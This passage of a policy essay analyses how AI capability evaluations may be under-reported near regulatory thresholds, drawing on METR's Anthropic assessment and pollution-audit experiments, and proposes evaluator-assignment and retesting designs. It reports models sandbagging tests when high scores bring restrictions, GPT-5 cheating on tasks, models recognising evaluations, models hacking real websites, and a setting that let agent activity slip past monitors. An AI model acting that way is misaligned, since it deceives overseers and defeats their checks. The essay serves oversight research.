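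Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version, nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, in the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company might want investors to hear that its research is accelerating, and the law punishes serious omissions in such a filing. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic moved from "not yet" to "imminently" in under three months, which suggests that it was not trying to stay below the threshold indefinitely.

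METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also less independent than its title suggests. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

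METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. It checked how Anthropic interpreted its test scores but did not produce scores of its own, so if Anthropic's staff had put too little work into eliciting Model 2's abilities, METR's estimate would also have been too low. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complicated work.

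Because this threshold is on the rate of improvement rather than the level of ability, past scores that were too low can make a company look closer to it. METR offered two explanations for why its estimate dropped to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. If an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, progress appears to be 1.9 times as fast in the second year. But if the middle score should have been 113, the gains were 13 and 16 points, and progress was only 1.2 times as fast.

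### How many results it would take

A statistical test of the prediction needs a baseline. Suppose that honest evaluators would place half of all near-threshold models below the line, and that the wish to avoid a restriction raises the share to 70 percent. We want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and an 80 percent chance of noticing the change if it is real. The standard formula for the number of results is:

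*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 46.6

We would need 47 near-threshold results, far more than developers have published. With only ten, at least nine would have to fall on the same side to pass the test. Evaluators who shaded results this much would produce nine or more low ones only about 15 percent of the time. Seven low results out of ten would be almost no evidence either way.

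The number needed is probably higher than 47, because nobody knows that the honest share is 50 percent. A researcher could estimate it from thresholds that trigger nothing unpleasant, but comparing the two kinds would take about 93 results of each. The formula also treats every result as independent, but the same few people at the same few companies produce most of them. If results came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, a researcher would need about 103 to learn as much as from 47 independent ones.

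A much larger distortion would take fewer results to detect. If under-reporting put 90 percent of near-threshold models below the line, the same formula shows that about ten results would be enough. Companies have already declared or conceded several crossings, so distortion on that scale looks unlikely under their current rules. Smaller effects, including one the size of the 44 percent of near misses that New York teachers raised, could easily go undetected.

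Whoever does the counting must also decide which results are near a threshold. If weak elicitation caused a dangerous model to score 30 against a threshold of 50, the sample would not include it.

### Deliberate, careless or uncertain

Even a clear excess of low results would leave open why they were low. Three causes could produce the same score, though they would leave different traces, mostly in records that developers keep private:

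| Cause | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|
| Deliberate under-reporting | A private estimate above the public one; tests that staff dropped after seeing the results |
| Careless testing | Errors that sometimes raise scores; equally thin testing of models far from any threshold |
| Honest uncertainty | Wide ranges in private documents too; outside evaluators who have the same trouble |

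There is good evidence of carelessness. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its old tests after the incidents at OpenAI. It is hard to see a motive for this mistake, which embarrassed Anthropic and could have raised scores as easily as lowered them, since a model that can reach the internet may find the answers there.

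There is also plenty of honest uncertainty about what models can do. METR measures models partly by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours, METR had too few long tasks to measure it well. The Decoder reported that METR called measurements in that range "unstable" and stopped giving precise figures. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' skills at AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR doesn't sell the models and would gain nothing from an artificially low estimate, so a developer that reports similar difficulty may well be telling the truth.

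The model being tested can lower the score too. Researchers have found that some models do worse on a test when told that a high score will bring a restriction. A model that sandbags in this way has the same incentive as an evaluator who wants to avoid the restriction, and an evaluator who missed the sandbagging could report a false result in good faith. To check for it, METR had an AI system review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review also showed that GPT-5 cheated on many tasks, which would raise its scores. METR also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The answers made METR more confident, but OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

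Retesting could separate deliberate shading from generally weak elicitation. Independent evaluators could retest many models a year later, using the best tools that were available at the time of the original tests. If models far from any threshold gained 4 points on average, that would show how much ordinary testing misses. If models that had scored just below a threshold gained 9, generally weak elicitation could not explain the extra 5 points. Chance would explain some of the difference, because some models just below a threshold would have scored unluckily low, but evaluators could estimate that part by rerunning the original test.

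The most useful evidence about Anthropic's staff survey would be when the company designed it. If the company chose the 16 people and wrote the questions before it knew what anyone thought of Opus 4.6, the survey was a poor measure chosen in good faith. It would look much worse if Anthropic had tried another measure first and switched to the survey after an unwelcome result. METR's published findings describe the survey's weaknesses but don't show which of these happened.

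## What reduces under-reporting

In the simple model of under-reporting, an evaluator understates a result when the consequence of an honest report (*K*) outweighs the burden of understating it (*c* for each point) plus the expected punishment (*pF*). A remedy must therefore reduce *K* or increase one of the other terms. No published experiment seems to have tested such remedies on AI evaluators, but economists have tested several at once on pollution auditors in India.

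### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years running. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

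*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half the factories under the old system. They assigned auditors to the other half at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

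Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In repeat checks, only 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. There were also more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a very low one. Auditors used these figures to mean "acceptable", much as juries used 39 shillings.

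| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

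Factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water and almost entirely among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because more truthful reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of harsh penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

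Random assignment and central payment reduced *K* for the auditor, who no longer lost a client by reporting bad news. The repeat checks made false reports more likely to be caught, and the accuracy bonus meant that auditors earned less if they were caught. Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the checks, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

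About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit, and the reform did little to change this. The dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. An AI developer could likewise never submit its most capable model for testing. A rule would therefore have to require testing for any model above some amount of training computation, including models the developer keeps for its own use.

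### A field with few evaluators

The same approach could work for AI if developers paid into a common fund and a public body chose the evaluators. New York's schools offer some support, since teachers there stopped raising near-miss scores when they graded other schools' papers. But the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. If four qualified, a developer would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same evaluator again each time. Each evaluator would expect to test every developer's models eventually and might want to stay on good terms with all of them.

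Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models, computing power and people who can answer questions, and a developer could punish an unwelcome report by being slow to provide any of these next time. A central fund would not prevent this, so the law would have to give the assigned evaluator a right to the same access whatever the last report had found.

Frequent rotation also has a drawback. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, and AI developers' systems are harder to learn than most. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it noticed that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR considered some of the flaws it found "highly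 non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of the systems. An evaluator who stays long enough to find such flaws may also come to share the developer's point of view. Assignments of two or three years might be a fair compromise, but nobody has tested this.

The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy. Two laboratories that measure smoke with the same equipment should get similar results, close to the true level, but two AI evaluators might agree only because neither put much work into elicitation. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to use only the same standard prompts. It would be better to pay for the highest score that another evaluator could reproduce on fresh tasks. That would encourage thorough elicitation, and the need to reproduce the result would discourage exaggeration.

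AI measurements are easier to check than smoke readings because a saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second evaluator can test exactly what the first one did. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a repeat reading ten days later may differ from the first even if both were taken honestly.

Some economists hope that evaluators in a small market will protect their reputations for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help, but they offer the American credit-rating agencies, which were few and well known, as a case where it was not enough. They cite a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex debts more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted which debts the agency would later downgrade, so the agency had better information than its published ratings showed.

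Voluntary standards for AI evaluators address the cruder conflicts of interest. In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the evaluators they rely on. Evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings. A developer could meet this last condition by paying a flat fee and still choose a more lenient evaluator the next year, which is how the old system in Gujarat failed.

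### Fewer choices for the measurer

China stopped city officials from handling the air pollution figures it judged them by. It introduced monitors that sent readings straight to the central government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported particle levels shortly before and after the changes. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the air did not change on the day, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 26 percent). People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, so the false readings had probably left some of them less protected than they wanted to be.

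Automating air monitoring makes *c* very large, because an official would have to tamper with the monitor instead of discarding a few bad hours of readings. A test of hacking skill can't be automated in the same way, because someone has to decide how to prompt the AI model and which tools to give it. A rule based on pretraining loss comes closer to automatic measurement, but it misses much of what makes a model dangerous.

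Evaluators can at least make their choices before they know the results. They could file a dated plan with a regulator that lists the model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of runs, the pass mark and when testing will stop. They could add tests later, but they would still have to report the planned ones. Such a plan would have shown whether Anthropic designed its survey of 16 staff before or after it saw other evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

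A common plan would also let outsiders compare companies. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for the whole industry, with a shared way of measuring it, and would let any company set a stricter one. They worked out a rough version for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a number. When researchers don't yet know what to measure, writing a plan in advance removes little of the discretion that matters.

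Which version of a model to test is easier to settle. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, outside cyber evaluators receive models with reduced safeguards so that they can measure capabilities accurately. A plan could require this for every threshold test. But Anthropic also warns that cyber evaluations reward persistence and working around obstacles, which makes them unusually likely to produce the kind of behaviour seen in recent incidents. A rule requiring more elicitation would therefore also have to require better containment.

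A fixed minimum amount of elicitation, like the one in Anthropic's old policy, is easy to check, but an evaluator can waste it on poor prompts, and evaluators tend to do no more than the minimum. A regulator could instead require evaluators to continue until, say, three serious attempts in a row to improve the score had each added less than one point. Someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the attempts were serious.

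Requiring evaluators to disclose every run would stop them from publishing only the lowest of five results. This should take little extra work, because computers already log what they run, and an auditor could compare those logs with the list of tests in the report. The developer might call an unwelcome run a practice attempt, so the rule should cover any run that uses the test tasks. Even then, the developer could practise on similar tasks, learn which setup scored worst and write that setup into its plan.

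All these rules go out of date quickly. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A plan that was demanding in January may be undemanding by December, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its fixed numbers. Anthropic could use fixed numbers and still deal with this problem if each plan expired after six months and an outside body wrote the next one.

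Retesting after release catches the choices the plan left open. A second evaluator would need to run the saved model twice, once with the tools that existed when the original report was written and once with the best current ones. The first result helps judge the original evaluator, and the second shows the public what the model can do now.

### Outsiders with access

An evaluator who works inside a company is more likely to learn about discarded tests and private estimates, which raises *p*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators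 with employee-like access, along with limits on the pace of development. He called the proposal an early outline.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Other governments have acted. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's transparency rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. In both cases, the developer apparently still picks the auditor or evaluator.

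In practice, Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. When METR reviewed its February risk report, Anthropic provided five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. By October, METR had staff on site, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

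Anthropic can still require METR to remove confidential material, and it used this right heavily in November. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures make it much harder for a company to remove something embarrassing without anyone noticing, although readers still can't check the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact, and that the evaluator control the text and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

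OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says the company's right to explain those limits publicly is essential. Apollo's team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors.

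That work is valuable, but it differs from checking whether a hacking score of 49 should have been 52. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment. To deter under-reporting at a capability threshold, evaluators would have to sit with the staff who do the elicitation, read the private estimates and run some of the tests themselves.

Embedded evaluators can also help detect sandbagging by the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version, shortly before release, learn too little, partly because models can recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2 percent of cases at the start of one stage of training and in more than 20 percent later. An evaluator who can test earlier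 versions may notice if a score stalls or falls as the model gets better at recognising tests.

Evaluators need more than access to a company's offices, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in companies may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Evaluators may also soften their reports to avoid being asked to leave.

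### Staff who know what happened

Employees see more than any visitor does. Suppose ten of them know that a reported figure is too low, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least one reports it rises to about 65 percent. In reality, colleagues influence one another, so silence or disclosure could spread through the group.

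California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and who report a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The law protects employees, so an outside evaluator's staff may need equivalent terms in their contracts. Before such a law existed, a reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked where a worried employee could go and suggested anonymous reports to named officials in the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Commerce. Another reader thought this was more a question for governments than for the company.

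Whistleblowers are most useful against plain falsehoods. An employee who sees a score of 52 changed to 49 knows that something is wrong, but one who sees the team choose a somewhat harder set of tasks may disapprove and still have nothing definite to report. Filing plans in advance would help here too, because departing from a filed plan is a specific act that a colleague can recognise and describe.

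Lawsuits raise the other half of the expected punishment, *F*, because a developer that hid a high score would risk paying for any harm that followed. The sum may be large, but the developer owes it only if the harm happens and the victims can trace it to the model. Amodei argues that new legislation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that complying with it should not protect them from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees but thinks liability is not enough by itself.

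A confidential report to a regulator instead reduces *K*, because a leading developer can give a warning without alerting its rivals. In Ding's model, this is enough to produce more warnings, though the developer still faces the restriction. A regulator would have trouble telling whether a confidential channel was working, because in the model the mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories that warn in public stays the same even when the channel makes rivals much less likely to speed up. Ding also finds that rewards for reporting reduce the risk of an accident only if the laboratory itself has little to lose from one, and only up to a limit.

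### A smaller jump at the line

A legislature can also reduce *K* directly by splitting one large consequence into several smaller ones. In the earlier example (*K* = 10, *c* = 2, *pF* = 4), developers with true scores from 50 to 53 under-reported because of a single threshold at 50. If the rule instead has steps at 40, 45, 50 and 55, each with a consequence of 2.5, avoiding a step is worth less than the expected punishment of 4, so nobody under-reports.

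Whether several small steps reduce under-reporting depends on the punishment. If *pF* is zero, a developer gains by understating any score up to 1.25 points above a step, so the four steps together give developers a reason to understate across 5 points of the scale. A single threshold costing 10 would also give them a reason to understate across 5 points, from 50 to 55. The steps make each understatement smaller, but if scores are evenly spread, there are just as many understatements. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator was lenient with factories slightly over the limit, yet auditors still reported most of them as slightly under it, because the auditors had so little to lose by doing so.

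Drawing the threshold at random after the report would have a similar effect to a smooth scale. If the threshold could fall anywhere from 40 to 60, each point of shading would reduce the chance of a restriction by 5 percentage points. With *K* at 10, the developer would gain 0.5 on average and lose 2 for each point. Evaluators would also have no fixed number to aim at. However, a developer that lost the draw would probably go to court, and a safety rule that treats two identical models differently is hard to defend.

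Early-warning levels are less vulnerable to under-reporting. If a score of 40 leads only to more frequent tests, a developer has little reason to hide it. An honest early report also makes later under-reporting riskier, because a developer that reported 46 in March would have to explain why a more capable model scored 44 in June.

But results can also bunch below a lower threshold if people see it as the first step towards a ban. Suppose that crossing the early-warning level raises the chance of an eventual restriction from 20 to 60 percent, perhaps because the regulator begins to look more closely. With *K* at 10, crossing it raises the developer's expected loss by 4, even though nothing happens immediately. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" concerned an early-warning threshold. Evaluators could aim just below such a threshold as easily as Frederick Byrne's jury aimed just below the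 one it faced.

A rule can also treat an inconclusive result as a crossing, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. This changes what a thin test is worth. Take a threshold of 50 and a test whose results vary with a standard deviation of 3, and suppose that a model stays below the line only if the upper end of the estimate (at one-sided 95 percent confidence) is under 50. With a single run, the result has to be about 45 or less:

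50 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 45.1

A model whose true score is 52 would pass about 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the evaluator only had to report a result below 50. Even if the evaluator ran the test five times and published the lowest result, the model would pass only about 5 percent of the time, instead of 77 percent.

The rule would give honest developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a harmless model with a true score of 47 would pass only 26 percent of the time with one run but 91 percent of the time with the average of nine. But the rule deals only with random variation. If weak elicitation has made every run ten points too low, averaging nine runs will make the result look more certain without correcting the error.

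### A worked design for one threshold

These remedies are stronger together. The example below uses invented numbers to show how they would combine under a hypothetical law on hacking ability, measured by a test of 100 tasks.

A public body keeps a list of qualified evaluators and randomly assigns one to each developer for two years. The evaluator receives a flat fee from a fund that developers pay into according to their revenue. The evaluator has a legal right to work inside the company, test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and read the developer's own results. The developer may dispute the score in public but can't choose a different evaluator.

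The public body draws the tasks from a secret pool, and the evaluator files a plan before seeing any results. The plan names four setups with different prompts and tools, and the evaluator runs each one nine times. The upper end of the estimate for the best setup's average determines the level. The evaluator discloses every run and can add setups but not remove them.

This procedure is designed to err towards overstatement. With the same standard deviation of 3, an average of nine runs has a standard error of 1, so using the upper end adds about 1.6 points. If the four setups are equally good, choosing the best adds about another point by chance. A model whose true score is 43 would typically be scored between 45 and 46. A developer that thinks this unfair can pay for more runs, which the same evaluator would carry out. With 36 runs of each setup, the total overstatement would fall to about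 1.3 points.

| Level | Minimum wait before release | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | None | Another test after three months |
| 40 to 44 | 25 days | Monthly tests and monitoring for misuse |
| 45 to 49 | 50 days | Identity checks for users who want help with hacking |
| 50 to 54 | 75 days | Stronger protection against theft of the model |
| 55 or more | 100 days | No release until outside reviewers accept the safeguards |

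A second evaluator, who never does first tests for that developer, would repeat the tests on a saved copy of the model within a month. The Gujarat scheme could afford to repeat only a fifth of its readings, but the public body could have every frontier model retested because so few appear each year. It would pay each evaluator a bonus for the highest score that the other could reproduce. Employees of the developer and the evaluators could confidentially report departures from the plan.

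The public body would still need a penalty for developers that hide results or give the evaluator a weakened model. A 25-day wait costs about 7 percent of a year's revenue from the model if sales during the delay are lost. If a retest exposes the deception half the time, the fine has to be more than twice that, or about 14 percent of the year's revenue. If the law imposed all 100 days at a single threshold, the fine would have to exceed 55 percent. For a model that earns $50 million a year, 14 percent is about $7 million, seven times California's current maximum for one violation.

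Under-reporting is hardest to deter at the top level, because nobody can say how long the reviewers will take. A developer that expects to wait a year there, instead of 75 days on the level below, would lose another 290 days of sales. The fine would then have to exceed about 1.6 years' revenue from the model. Having two evaluators test every model near 55 at the same time, without knowing each other's results, might raise the chance of detection to 90 percent. That would lower the necessary fine to about 88 percent of a year's revenue. A legislature could plausibly impose a fine that size on a large company, but it might bankrupt a small one.
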